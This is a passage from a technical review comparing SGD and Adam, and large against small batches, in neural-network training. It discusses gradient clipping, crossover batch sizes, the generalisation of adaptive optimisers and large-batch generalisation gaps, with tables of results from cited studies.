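Glentis and colleagues studied this limit in a 130-million-parameter model trained with half a million tokens per batch. Adam's tuned learning rate was 0.003 and SGD's was 0.5, but Adam also divides by √v̂, which is very small because gradients in language models are very small. Its effective learning rates therefore mostly lay between 100 and 10,000, two to four orders of magnitude above SGD's. By the end of training, Adam's weights had moved about 1,300 units from their starting point, and SGD's had moved 34.

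Larger batches make this worse by averaging away more of the gradient noise, which shrinks the gradients relative to the weights. The ratio of weight size to gradient size averaged about 5,900 with 64 sequences per batch and 58,000 with 65,536 sequences.

SGD diverged when Glentis and colleagues raised its learning rate further, and they identified two causes. The gradients of whole layers spiked, especially early in training, and in the output layer the rows for common words had much larger gradients than the rest. The second problem also grows with batch size. Early in training, if a word has frequency q and each batch contains B tokens, the squared size of its row's gradient is roughly proportional to

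q/B + q²

If one word makes up 1% of the text and another makes up 0.01%, the common word's gradient is about 10 times as large as the rare word's with 10 tokens per batch, and about 100 times as large with a million tokens per batch.

Glentis and colleagues therefore clipped the update of each layer and, separately, the momentum of each word's row in the output layer. SGD could then use learning rates of 100 to 300:

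| Parameters | Adam | SGD | SGD with both kinds of clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.11 | 5.07 | 3.24 |
| 350 million | 2.78 | 4.14 | 2.85 |
| 1 billion | 2.51 | 3.95 | 2.60 |
| 7 billion | 2.21 | 3.48 | 2.26 |

Clipping closed about 94% of the gap in validation loss for the 1-billion-parameter model and 96% for the largest model. Both kinds of clipping were necessary, since the 130-million-parameter model diverged at a learning rate of 5 or below with either one alone. But during 98% of training, clipping affected fewer than 100 of the 32,000 output rows.

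The improvement from the new clipping is measured against a weak SGD baseline. Glentis and colleagues fixed SGD's momentum at 0.9 and found a gap between SGD and Adam of 1.96 for their smallest model. Srećković and colleagues tuned momentum, clipped the overall gradient, and found a gap of 0.81 with the same number of tokens per batch. The models and datasets differ, but better tuning would probably have removed some of the gap that the new clipping removed.

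Another experiment suggests that SGD's higher loss comes from the direction of its steps rather than their length. Srećković and colleagues combined the direction of one optimiser's update with the length of the other's. Adam's direction with SGD's length performed about as well as Adam, while SGD's direction with Adam's length performed about as badly as SGD. The two findings may be compatible if a few oversized entries distort SGD's direction, because clipping those entries changes the direction and also permits a higher learning rate. But neither group ran the other's test. Srećković and colleagues did try clipping the largest 10% of momentum entries, which narrowed the gap without closing it.

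### The crossover batch size

The crossover batch size is the batch size at which tuned SGD and tuned Adam reach the same final training loss on the same amount of data. SGD reaches a lower loss with smaller batches, and Adam does with larger ones. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues found that the advantage shifted from SGD towards Adam as batch size increased on all four kinds of data they tested, with and without Transformers. The shift also appeared in a 250-million-parameter GPT, a 128-million-parameter vision Transformer, and runs with weight decay.

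The batch size at which Adam starts to beat SGD depends on both the data and the network. It was largest on images, for both the vision Transformer and ResNet50, which fits SGD's long record of success on image tasks. In two cases there was no crossover. Adam beat SGD on the genome data even at a batch size of 1, and SGD beat Adam on ResNet50 even at a batch size of 65,536.

The gap in training loss between Adam and SGD also depends on the amount of training, separately from the batch size. When Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained the vision Transformer for up to 16 epochs, the gap shrank towards zero whichever optimiser had been ahead. They also trained a GPT with Adam at a constant learning rate, then continued from several saved checkpoints with either Adam or SGD while lowering the rate. On 10 million tokens repeated for 80 epochs, both optimisers approached zero loss, though SGD took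 longer. On a billion tokens seen once, SGD had a higher loss than Adam from every checkpoint, so a bad start is not the only reason SGD does worse on language models.

### Normalised SGD against sign descent

To explain the crossover, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues replaced both optimisers with simpler ones. Normalised SGD stands in for clipped SGD, and sign descent stands in for Adam. If m is the running average of gradients, the updates are

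normalised SGD: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m/‖m‖
sign descent: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η sign(m)

Normalised SGD takes a step of total length η and, unlike sign descent, keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries.

An existing theorem limits how large the gradient can remain after training on T examples in batches of B. With the best learning rate and momentum, and ignoring constant factors, the limit is

(Lδ)^(1/4) (ρσ)^(1/2) / T^(1/4) + (ρσ)² / (LδTB)^(1/2) + (Lδ)^(3/4) B / ((ρσ)^(1/2) T^(3/4))

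Here δ is the initial excess loss, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise for one example, and L measures curvature. The value of ρ is 1 for normalised SGD and √d for sign descent, where d is the number of parameters. L also differs between the two methods.

On a quadratic loss, L is the largest curvature for normalised SGD and the sum of the curvatures for sign descent. Let r be the sum divided by the largest curvature. Then r is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the curvature, and equals d if all d directions are equally curved.

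The first two terms of the limit always favour normalised SGD. The third is the cost of taking fewer steps, which grows in proportion to B, and it favours sign descent when r is below the cube root of d. This gives two cases:

- If r is below the cube root of d, sign descent wins once batches are large enough, and it may win at every batch size.
- If r is above the cube root of d, normalised SGD wins at every batch size.

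With a million parameters, the cube root of the parameter count is 100. If the j-th largest curvature is proportional to 1/j, r is about 14, below 100, and sign descent does better at large batch sizes. If it is proportional to 1/√j, r is about 2,000, above 100, and normalised SGD does better at every batch size. So sign descent does better with large batches when curvature is concentrated in a few directions.

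The model can reproduce all three patterns in the experiments: a crossover on most tasks, Adam ahead throughout on the genome data, and SGD ahead throughout on ResNet50. But Zhang, Islamov and colleagues assigned the tasks to these cases after seeing the results, without measuring r. The model also compares only upper limits, and the optimisers may do much better than these. The limits are also hard to compare directly, because one applies to the Euclidean length of the gradient and the other to the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which can be up to √d times larger.

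### Which causes are necessary or sufficient

| Proposed cause | A gap without it | The cause without Adam ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise | Full-batch language tasks | Language models with very small batches |
| Uneven word or class frequencies | Genome and molecule data | Vision Transformer on ImageNet-21K |
| Attention | Gated convolutions on text | Vision Transformer on ImageNet-21K |
| Blocks with different curvature | No clean test | Probably the same vision Transformer |
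| Large batches | Genome data at batch size 1 | ResNet50 with 65,536 images per batch |

None of these causes is necessary or sufficient, although this is less certain for curvature, where the evidence is indirect. They can still contribute, and the large effect of the output layer suggests that uneven word frequencies do so in language models. Measuring r across these networks would directly test the batch-size model, which predicts that r, relative to the number of parameters, is higher for ResNet50 than for the networks where Adam overtakes SGD.

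## Whether adaptive methods generalise worse than SGD

One optimiser generalises worse than another if the networks it trains fit the training data equally well but do worse on new data. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues argued in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) that Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad generalise worse than SGD. Their evidence was a constructed problem on which the adaptive methods fail, and experiments on four real tasks.

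### A problem that SGD solves and Adam does not

When a model has more parameters than training examples, many different sets of weights can fit the data perfectly, and the optimiser determines which one training reaches. In the constructed problem, each example has a label that is +1 with probability p, slightly above one half, and −1 otherwise. It has three kinds of feature:

- one feature equal to the label
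- two constant features, which equal 1 for every example
- private features, which equal 1 for this example and 0 for all others (one if the label is +1, five if it is −1)

Only the first feature helps to classify new examples. The model computes a weighted sum of the features and predicts the class from its sign. Training starts with every weight at zero and minimises the squared difference between this sum and the label.

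Suppose there are ten training examples, six positive and four negative. The first gradient has size 10 for the label feature, 2 for each constant feature and 1 for each private feature. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, whereas Adam divides each gradient by its size and so moves every weight equally far.

Adam's weights also stay equal in size. If they all have size s, the prediction is s(1 + 2 + 1) = 4s for a positive example and s(−1 + 2 − 5) = −4s for a negative one. All ten errors have the same size, so the gradient's components stay in the ratio 10 to 2 to 1, which Adam's scaling removes again at the next step. Training ends at s = 0.25, where the model fits every example exactly.

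SGD's weights are always a combination of the training examples' feature vectors. Only one such combination fits the data exactly, and it has the smallest Euclidean length of all exact solutions:

| | SGD | Adam, RMSProp, AdaGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the label feature | 0.756 | 0.25 |
| Weight of each constant feature | 0.087 | 0.25 |
| Private weight, positive example | 0.070 | 0.25 |
| Private weight, negative example | −0.084 | −0.25 |
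| Prediction for a new positive example | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Prediction for a new negative example | −0.58 | 0.25 |

The private features of a new example have zero weight, because training never touched them. Under Adam, the two constant features then outvote the label feature, and the model classifies every new example as positive. Its test error is 1 − p, which is close to one half when p is. SGD makes no errors. (The paper's printed formula for SGD's weights contains a sign error and an arithmetic slip, neither of which affects this conclusion.)

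The proof for the adaptive methods requires full-batch gradients, initial weights of exactly zero, ε = 0, no weight decay, and more positive than negative examples in the training set. If p = 0.51, the training set needs about 10,000 examples for a positive majority to be 98% likely. A very large ε would make Adam behave like SGD, which would remove the effect.

Wilson and colleagues' example is deliberately extreme, but they argue that real data often have a similar structure, with a few frequent, useful features and many rare ones that each seem to predict a single training label. Adam takes large steps on rarely active weights, which helps it learn rare words in language models but also helps it memorise training labels in data like these.

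### The experiments on real tasks

Wilson and colleagues trained four networks with SGD, SGD with momentum, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam, five times each. For each optimiser they tried at least five learning rates, adding more whenever the best one was at the edge of the grid. On CIFAR-10, the grid ran from 0.01 to 2 for SGD and from 0.00005 to 0.005 for Adam. They also tuned how the learning rate decayed, but left ε and the betas at their defaults.

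| Task | Best η, SGD | Best η, Adam | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, convolutional network | 0.5 | 0.0003 | Test error 7.65% for SGD, 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method |
| Next character in *War and Peace*, recurrent network | 1 | 0.000625 | Test loss 1.212 for SGD, with RMSProp close behind |
| Sentence parsing, discriminative model | 0.1 | 0.002 | Validation score 91.24 for SGD, 91.11 for Adam |
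| Sentence parsing, generative model | 0.5 | 0.0005 | SGD had the best validation perplexity and Adam the worst |

The largest difference they report in numbers is 1.95 points, on CIFAR-10. Part of it may come from a worse fit to the training data rather than worse generalisation, because SGD was also ahead on the training images by epoch 100.

The generative parser gives clearer evidence that Adam generalises worse, since Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst validation perplexity. On the discriminative parser, Adam reached its best validation score after 6 epochs, and SGD needed 18 to match it. After epoch 6, Adam kept improving on the training set but not on the validation set.

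### Weight decay and Adam's division

One reply is that Adam's weight decay was faulty. Many implementations shrink the weights by adding a penalty of ½λθ² to the loss, called L2 regularisation, which adds λθ to the gradient. Leaving out momentum, the updates are

SGD: θ − η(g + λθ) = (1 − ηλ) θ − ηg
Adam: θ − η(g + λθ)/(√v̂ + ε) = (1 − ηλ/(√v̂ + ε)) θ − ηg/(√v̂ + ε)

With an L2 penalty, SGD shrinks every weight by the same fraction per step, but Adam shrinks a weight less if its gradients have been large. At a learning rate η = 0.001 and penalty coefficient λ = 0.0005, a weight whose divisor √v̂ is 0.01 would halve in about 14,000 steps if nothing else moved it, while a weight whose divisor is 1 would take about 1.4 million. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no single λ can make the decay uniform unless all the divisors are equal. AdamW decays the weights in a separate step, which multiplies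 every weight by 1 − ηλ.

Loshchilov and Hutter compared Adam with AdamW, which decouples weight decay from the gradient update, on residual networks with CIFAR-10. In a grid search over learning rate and regularisation strength, an L2 penalty did not improve Adam's best results, while AdamW's best results rivalled SGD's. In runs of 1,800 epochs, AdamW's test error was about 15% lower than Adam's in relative terms. It was also lower at similar training loss, so decoupling the decay narrowed the train–test gap.

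AdamW with periodic learning-rate restarts closed most of the gap to SGD on CIFAR-10 and did about as well as SGD on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. These experiments covered only image classification, so they do not explain Adam's results on the parsing tasks.

### Tuning ε

In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) attributed the worse generalisation of adaptive methods to poor tuning. Adam with a large enough ε behaves like SGD with momentum, so a well-tuned Adam should never do worse than SGD with momentum, on test error or any other measure.

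Choi and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 comparison using Wilson and colleagues' released code. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, Adam and RMSProp again had higher test error than SGD. When they also tuned momentum and ε, with 16 runs per optimiser in the final search, SGD, momentum, RMSProp and Adam reached nearly identical test error. Wilson and colleagues had chosen the best run on this task by training loss, but choosing it by validation error did not change the original result.

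How Adam caught up matters for interpreting this. Choi and colleagues checked that the best settings lay inside their search ranges and not at the edges. The final ranges for Adam's ε were:

| Network and data | Range of ε |
|---|---|
| Transformer, text | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 images | 10⁻³ to 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet images | 10⁻² to 10² |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 images (the rerun) | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ |

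In the rerun, Adam matched SGD when ε was above a million. At that size, the amount Adam divides each update by is practically constant, so Adam is effectively SGD with momentum. The result supports the claim that a fully tuned Adam need not generalise worse than SGD, but it does not show that rescaling each parameter's update separately is harmless.

Another of their experiments is better evidence for that. They trained the same network in their own set-up, left ε at its default and tuned only the learning rate and its schedule. All four optimisers again reached the same test error, within the margin of error.

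The dispute is therefore partly about how Adam should be tuned for the comparison. Wilson and colleagues left ε at its default, as most people do, whereas Choi and colleagues tuned it along with Adam's other hyperparameters. Choi and colleagues' conclusion assumes a budget of tens to hundreds of runs, and they chose the final search ranges after exploratory runs. They also kept the batch size fixed on each task.

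### Test accuracy in recent benchmarks

Recent image benchmarks show little difference between AdamW and SGD on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and a large advantage for AdamW on vision Transformers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Optimization Methods*, trained both kinds of network on ImageNet, and *SoftSignSGD(S3)* contains a similar comparison. Test accuracy in per cent was:

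| Source | Network | SGD | Adam | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50, 100 epochs | 75.9 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| | ResNet-50, 300 epochs | 78.7 | – | 78.9 |
| | ViT-S, 100 epochs | 64.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 |
| | ViT-S, 300 epochs | 73.8 | – | 79.9 |
| *SoftSignSGD(S3)* | ResNet-50 | 77.5 | – | 77.3 |
| | ViT-B/16 | 61.0 | – | 79.5 |

Adam without decoupled weight decay is still 1.4 points behind SGD on ResNet-50, as the work on weight decay would predict. AdamW and SGD differ by at most 0.4 points there, and which of them does better varies between the two papers.

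Neither comparison is controlled well enough to establish differences that small. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, and only on the Transformer, then used the same rate for ResNet-50. On ResNet-50 they also used different loss functions for SGD and AdamW, because SGD was unstable with the one they used for AdamW. *SoftSignSGD(S3)* proposes a rival optimiser, so its baselines may have received less tuning.

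SGD's deficit on the vision Transformers is far too large for such details to explain, but much of it probably comes from slow progress in training rather than a wider train–test gap. Tripling the length of training raised SGD's accuracy on ViT-S by 9.4 points and AdamW's by 4.7.

Whether Adam generalises worse than SGD can also depend on the batch size. When Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained their vision Transformer on ImageNet-21K, SGD had the higher validation accuracy at small batch sizes, and Adam did at large ones.

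### When a model sees each example only once

The constructed problem requires training until the model fits every example, so that the result depends on which perfect fit the optimiser reaches. A language model that makes one pass through its data never fits every example. Memorising a feature unique to one example does not help it, because it does not see that example again.

Because the train–test gap stays close to zero in this setting, the optimiser with the lower training loss should also have the lower test loss. The results of Zhang, Islamov and colleagues for a 50-million-parameter GPT are consistent with this. As the batch size grew, the advantage moved from SGD to Adam in both training and validation loss. Whether Adam is better than SGD for pretraining therefore depends mostly on which one lowers the training loss more.

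Generalisation becomes a separate question again when someone fine-tunes a pretrained model on a small dataset for many epochs. In the few-shot CLIP experiments in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, one version of the model classified 60.2% of test images correctly before fine-tuning. With 16 training images per class, SGD raised this to 79.1%, while Adam lowered it to 35.0%. A larger version scored 71.3% before fine-tuning and at most 49.2% after fine-tuning with AdamW. Changing the weight decay from 0.001 to 0.1 moved AdamW's accuracy by no more than 1.5 points, so decoupled decay does not solve this problem.

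These results show a different kind of problem from the small deficits on CIFAR-10. A model that ends up far worse than it started has lost abilities it already had, which suggests that Adam's updates were too large for the pretrained weights. The improvement from shortening Adam's first step, described earlier, also suggests this.

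## The evidence for a large-batch generalisation gap

Large batches have a similar reputation to Adam's: many people believe that they fit the training data well but do worse on new data. The best-known evidence comes from Keskar and colleagues, who ran the comparison described earlier, Adam with batches of 256 against batches of 10% of the training set, on six networks in all. The large batch was 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and about 72,000 examples for the TIMIT speech data. Average accuracy over five runs, in per cent, was:

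| Network | Data | Training, small / large batch | Test, small / large batch | Large-batch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST digits | 99.66 / 99.92 | 98.03 / 97.81 | 0.22 |
| Fully connected | TIMIT speech | 99.99 / 98.35 | 64.02 / 59.45 | 4.57 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 99.89 / 99.66 | 80.04 / 77.26 | 2.78 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 99.99 / 99.99 | 89.24 / 87.26 | 1.98 |
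| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 99.56 / 99.88 | 49.58 / 46.45 | 3.13 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 99.10 / 99.57 | 63.08 / 57.81 | 5.27 |

The large batch performed worse on the test set in all six comparisons. In four of them it fitted the training set at least as well as the small batch did, so its worse test results came entirely from a wider gap between training and test performance.

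Keskar and colleagues ruled out ordinary overfitting, in which test accuracy peaks and then falls as the network memorises quirks of the training set. Test accuracy in their runs levelled off without falling, so stopping earlier would not have helped. They attributed the gap to the sharpness of the minima that large batches reach, an explanation the next section examines.

The experiment's design does not rule out other explanations. Shallue and colleagues point out that Keskar and colleagues used the same learning rate at both batch sizes. They also suspect a problem with batch normalisation, which many networks use to rescale each internal signal by its mean and standard deviation over the batch. If those statistics come from the full batch, changing the batch size also changes the function the network computes during training.

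### Three versions of the claim

"Large batches generalise worse" can mean three things, depending on what the comparison holds fixed. Take 50,000 training images and a baseline of 200 epochs with batches of 128, which is about 78,000 steps. A run with batches of 4,096 can have:

- *Equal epochs.* It also trains for 200 epochs, which gives it only about 2,400 steps.
- *Equal steps.* It also takes 78,000 steps, which requires 6,400 epochs and 32 times the computation.
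- *Full retuning.* The learning rate, schedule, regularisation and length of training can all change, and the comparison is between the best results at each batch size.

### Equal epochs

Hoffer and colleagues trained image classifiers using SGD with momentum and batches of 4,096, against a baseline of 128 (256 for the Wide ResNet). They then added three remedies one at a time. The first raised the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size. The second was Ghost Batch Normalization, which splits the large batch into groups of 128 examples and normalises each group with its own statistics. The third trained for as many steps as the baseline. Validation accuracy in per cent was:

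| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | + learning rate | + ghost normalisation | + equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27 | 97.05 | 97.55 | 97.60 | 98.53 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80 | 83.95 | 86.15 | 86.40 | 88.20 |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 89.30 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.10 | 88.60 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.38 | 57.50 | 63.20 |
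| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 68.15 | 69.05 | 71.20 | 73.57 |

The first four columns of results compare runs trained for the same number of epochs. Without any remedy, the large batch lost between 1.2 and 9.8 points. The higher learning rate and ghost normalisation reduced the gap to between 0.7 and 3.8 points. Ghost normalisation added 2.9 points to VGG and almost nothing to the two shallow convolutional networks.

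On a larger dataset, a large batch can match a small one without any extra epochs. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs at every batch size. Going from 256 images per batch to 8,192 cut the number of steps from about 450,000 to 14,000 and the training time from 29 hours to one. The validation error was 23.60% at 256. At 8,192 it depended on how they set the learning rate:

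| Learning rate at batch size 8,192 | Validation error |
|---|---|
| 0.1, the same as at 256 | 41.67% |
| 0.57, square-root rule | 26.22% |
| 3.2, linear rule, no warm-up | 24.84% |
| 3.2, linear rule, gradual warm-up over 5 epochs | 23.74% |

Changing only the learning rate and its schedule therefore shrank an 18-point gap to 0.14 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The run without warm-up also had a training error about 2.1 points above the baseline's, so its poor validation result reflected slow progress in training. Beyond a batch size of 8,192, the validation error rose, but the training error was also higher throughout the run.

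One likely reason the large batch succeeded on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10 is that it allowed more training steps. A batch of 8,192 gives 156 steps per epoch on ImageNet, while a batch of 4,096 gives only 12 on CIFAR-10.

Equal-epoch comparisons are weak evidence about generalisation because the large batch usually fits the training data worse too. In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tuned the learning rate at each batch size. With plain SGD, test accuracy was flat up to a batch size of about 512 and then fell, and the training loss worsened at about the same point.

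### Equal steps

When Hoffer and colleagues trained with large batches for as many steps as with small ones, large-batch accuracy matched or exceeded small-batch accuracy on five networks and was 0.13 points lower on the sixth. They concluded that the gap comes from too few updates, not from the batch size itself.

Hoffer and colleagues based this idea on how far the weights travel. During the first phase of training, when the learning rate is high, the weights' distance from their starting point grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, at every batch size. If that relationship is exact, 2,400 steps take the weights about 69% as far as 78,000 steps. The researchers compared the weights to a particle moving at random over a hilly landscape, where the time needed to cross a hill grows exponentially with its height. If good minima lie far from the start, a run with few steps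 may not reach them. The researchers also found that continuing at the high learning rate after the validation error had stopped falling improved the final accuracy.

Logarithmic growth alone does not establish the random-walk picture. Hoffer and colleagues mention a later proof that weights also grow logarithmically in logistic regression when a straight boundary can separate the classes, even though the loss in that problem has no hills to cross.

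Smith and colleagues ran a stricter test with much larger batches. They gave the Wide ResNet 9,765 steps at every batch size and searched a grid of learning rates for each one. They computed batch-normalisation statistics on groups of 64 images throughout:

| Batch size | Epochs | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 4,096 | 800 | 0.025 | 94.7% |
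| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

Test accuracy at first rose with batch size, because the runs with the smallest batches had not trained for long enough. Between batch sizes of 2,048 and 16,384, it fell by 2.4 points although the training loss was two-thirds lower, so slow progress cannot explain this large-batch gap. The run with 16,384 images per batch saw each image 3,200 times and might have overfitted through repetition, but Smith and colleagues found no better accuracy in shorter runs at that batch size.

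The result is compatible with that of Hoffer and colleagues, whose batches of 4,096 fall in the range where accuracy barely changed. The batch size at which accuracy drops depends on the network and the number of steps. Without batch normalisation, and with 156,250 steps, the same Wide ResNet reached its highest accuracy, 94.6%, at a batch size of 128. At 1,024 it reached 93.8%, even though its training loss was less than a quarter as high. A larger Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.2% at 2,048 to 78.1% at 8,192, again with a lower training loss. In a small autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, the effect was very weak.

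### Full retuning

Shallue and colleagues, who retuned the optimiser at every batch size, also tested whether batch size affects solution quality. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, with 100 combinations of settings per batch size. Each run continued until accuracy stopped improving, which took millions of steps for small batches and thousands of epochs for large ones. The best results at each batch size were so close that the differences could be due to random variation. Small batches gave better results when the number of epochs was fixed, whereas large batches did when the number of steps was fixed.

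They concluded that larger batches do not necessarily harm test performance, but both of these datasets are small and easy, and their ImageNet results support a weaker conclusion. ResNet-50 could not reach the target error of 25% with batches above 16,384 until they added label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than full probability. By reducing overfitting, label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes, but it had no visible effect at small ones. A stronger weight penalty and gradient noise had both failed. Smith and colleagues count these results as support for their own view, since large batches needed extra regularisation to match smaller ones.

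Keskar and colleagues had already seen something similar when they trained their four CIFAR networks on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images. Large-batch training was 1.1 and 1.5 points behind small-batch training on the two shallow networks, and 0.4 and 2.8 points ahead on the two deep ones.

The most extreme test uses the whole dataset as a single batch. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, adding changes one after another:

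| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128, 300 epochs | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, 300 epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
| + 3,000 epochs, with long warm-up and higher learning rate | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| + gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| + gradient penalty, with doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| + penalty on smaller blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

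After clipping, the full-batch network fitted the training data about as well as the SGD baseline, but its validation error was still about 6%, compared with about 4%. The gradient penalty removed most of this difference. Geiping and colleagues divided the training images into fixed blocks and minimised

L + (η/4) × the average over blocks of ‖∇L_block‖²

where L is the loss on all the data and η is the learning rate. Suppose two blocks have gradients of +1 and −1. The full gradient is zero, so ordinary gradient descent would stop, but the penalty is η/4 and pushes the weights towards places where each block's own gradient is small. Theory attributes a similar preference to small-batch SGD. Adding the penalty to SGD itself raised accuracy only to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs.

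The same recipe matched or beat SGD on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 without further tuning. To rule out randomness from image augmentation, Geiping and colleagues also trained on a fixed dataset ten times larger, made of augmented copies. The full-batch network reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. Geiping and colleagues do not recommend the method in practice, since it takes ten times as many epochs and the penalty requires extra gradient computations. Their results show that a large batch can match a small one with the right regularisation, at least on CIFAR-10.

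### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Largest batch | What it held fixed | What it adapted to the large batch | Large batch worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keskar and colleagues | 10% of the data | Learning rate | Nothing | Yes |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 4,096 | Steps | Learning rate, normalisation | No |
| Goyal and colleagues | 65,536 | Epochs | Learning rate, warm-up | Only above 8,192 |
| Shallue and colleagues | Varied by task | Steps, epochs or neither | Learning rate, momentum, schedule, label smoothing | No, once tuned |
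| Smith and colleagues | 32,768 | Steps | Learning rate | Only above 8,192 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 50,000 | Nothing | Schedule, clipping, penalty | No |

The studies measured different things, and their results are more consistent than their conclusions. Hoffer and colleagues' figures for ResNet-44 give a rough breakdown of the 6.7 points of accuracy lost with large batches. Raising the learning rate recovered 3.2 points, ghost normalisation another 1.2, and extra training steps 2.6, slightly more than the 2.3 still missing. A comparison that adjusts none of these will overstate the effect of batch size.

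Batch normalisation probably matters less for the disagreement between the later studies. Goyal and colleagues computed its statistics on 32 images and Smith and colleagues on 64, whatever the batch size. Smith and colleagues also found a gap in networks without batch normalisation.

Smith and colleagues kept regularisation (the weight penalty and data augmentation) the same at every batch size, and found that very large batches lose accuracy. Shallue and colleagues instead asked whether a large batch can match a small one when every setting can be changed. On image classifiers, large batches can be at a disadvantage under a fixed recipe, and stronger regularisation can offset it.

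These results are five to ten years old. *Tula* (2026), a paper on distributed training, reports an image experiment in which test accuracy still declined with batch size in every model. AlexNet's accuracy dropped from 82% at a batch size of 128 to 37% at 2,048. This 45-point loss is far larger than in any of the tuned comparisons above, and closer to what Goyal and colleagues saw when they left the learning rate unchanged, so poorly adapted settings may account for much of it.

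### Language models that see their data once

A language model that makes a single pass through its data has almost no train–test gap, because every batch is new. If a large-batch run ends with a higher test loss, the cause is therefore poorer optimisation. Gradient noise can still affect the result, but only by changing how fast the loss falls. This reasoning is slightly inexact because real datasets contain some duplicated documents.

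Only the equal-epochs version of the claim applies here, because a large batch can take as many steps as a small one only by training on more text. The shortfall can be small. In the runs by Merrill and colleagues described earlier, increasing the batch from 1,024 to 4,096 documents raised the final loss by 0.002. Shallue and colleagues trained Transformers on a billion-word text dataset and could not train any of them long enough for the error to stop improving, so the best result came from the most computation.

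### Language models that repeat their data

The results differ when a language model passes over the same text many times. Smith and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, for 16,560 steps at each batch size. With batches of 64, the test perplexity was 81.7 and the training perplexity 23.3. With batches of 256, the test perplexity was worse, at 92.2, but the training perplexity was better, at 15.7. Training with the larger batches involved 160 passes through the data instead of 40. In longer training with batches of 64, test perplexity began to rise after 56 passes, so repetition may explain part of the difference.

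*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) tested for the gap by training three modern Transformers, of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on a billion tokens of web text in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Min tuned AdamW's learning rate, the weight decay and the number of epochs separately at each batch size, which is full retuning or close to it. The best batch size was near 64 sequences for all three models, and both larger and smaller batches did worse. For the largest model, the best validation loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 and 3.124 with batches of 512.

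The training curves of the 1.5-billion-parameter model show both an optimisation shortfall and a generalisation gap. Early on, the run with batches of 512 had a higher training loss than the run with batches of 64 because it took fewer steps per epoch. Later its training loss fell below that of the small-batch run, but its validation loss stayed higher and eventually rose. It therefore overfitted in the ordinary sense, unlike the networks of Keskar and colleagues. Training for longer could not close the gap, because the large-batch run did best after 8 epochs, or about 3,800 steps, and would have needed 160 epochs to match the 76,000 steps of the best small-batch run.

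Very small batches failed for a different reason, which Min takes to be overfitting from the additional steps. Batches of 16 ended with a lower training loss than batches of 64 but a higher validation loss.

As with the image models, stronger regularisation narrowed the gap. Min compared several ways of presenting the same billion tokens to the 1.5-billion-parameter model, then also tied the input and output embeddings (the tables that convert words into vectors and back) and applied weight decay to them:

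| Recipe | Loss, batch 64 | Loss, batch 512 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sequences and batches every epoch | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Same sequences, shuffled into new batches | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
| Documents repacked into new sequences | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |
| Repacked, with tied and decayed embeddings | 2.946 | 3.030 | 0.084 |

The large batch gained nearly three times as much from these changes as the small one, but more than 40% of the original gap remained. For the two smaller models, the improved recipe raised the best batch size from 64 to 128. Min also tried adding structured noise to the gradient and shrinking the batch during training, but neither consistently improved results.

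The best batch size also grew as the amount of unique text increased from 0.3 billion to 3 billion tokens, because overfitting set in later. Two published formulas for single-pass training give batch sizes about 3 and 5 times larger than Min's best for the same amount of computation. Part of the remaining gap may come from tuning, since Min's search did not cover Adam's β2, which usually needs to be lower for larger batches.

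## Sharp minima as an explanation of the gap

Keskar and colleagues explained the large-batch gap by the shape of the loss surface around the final weights. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

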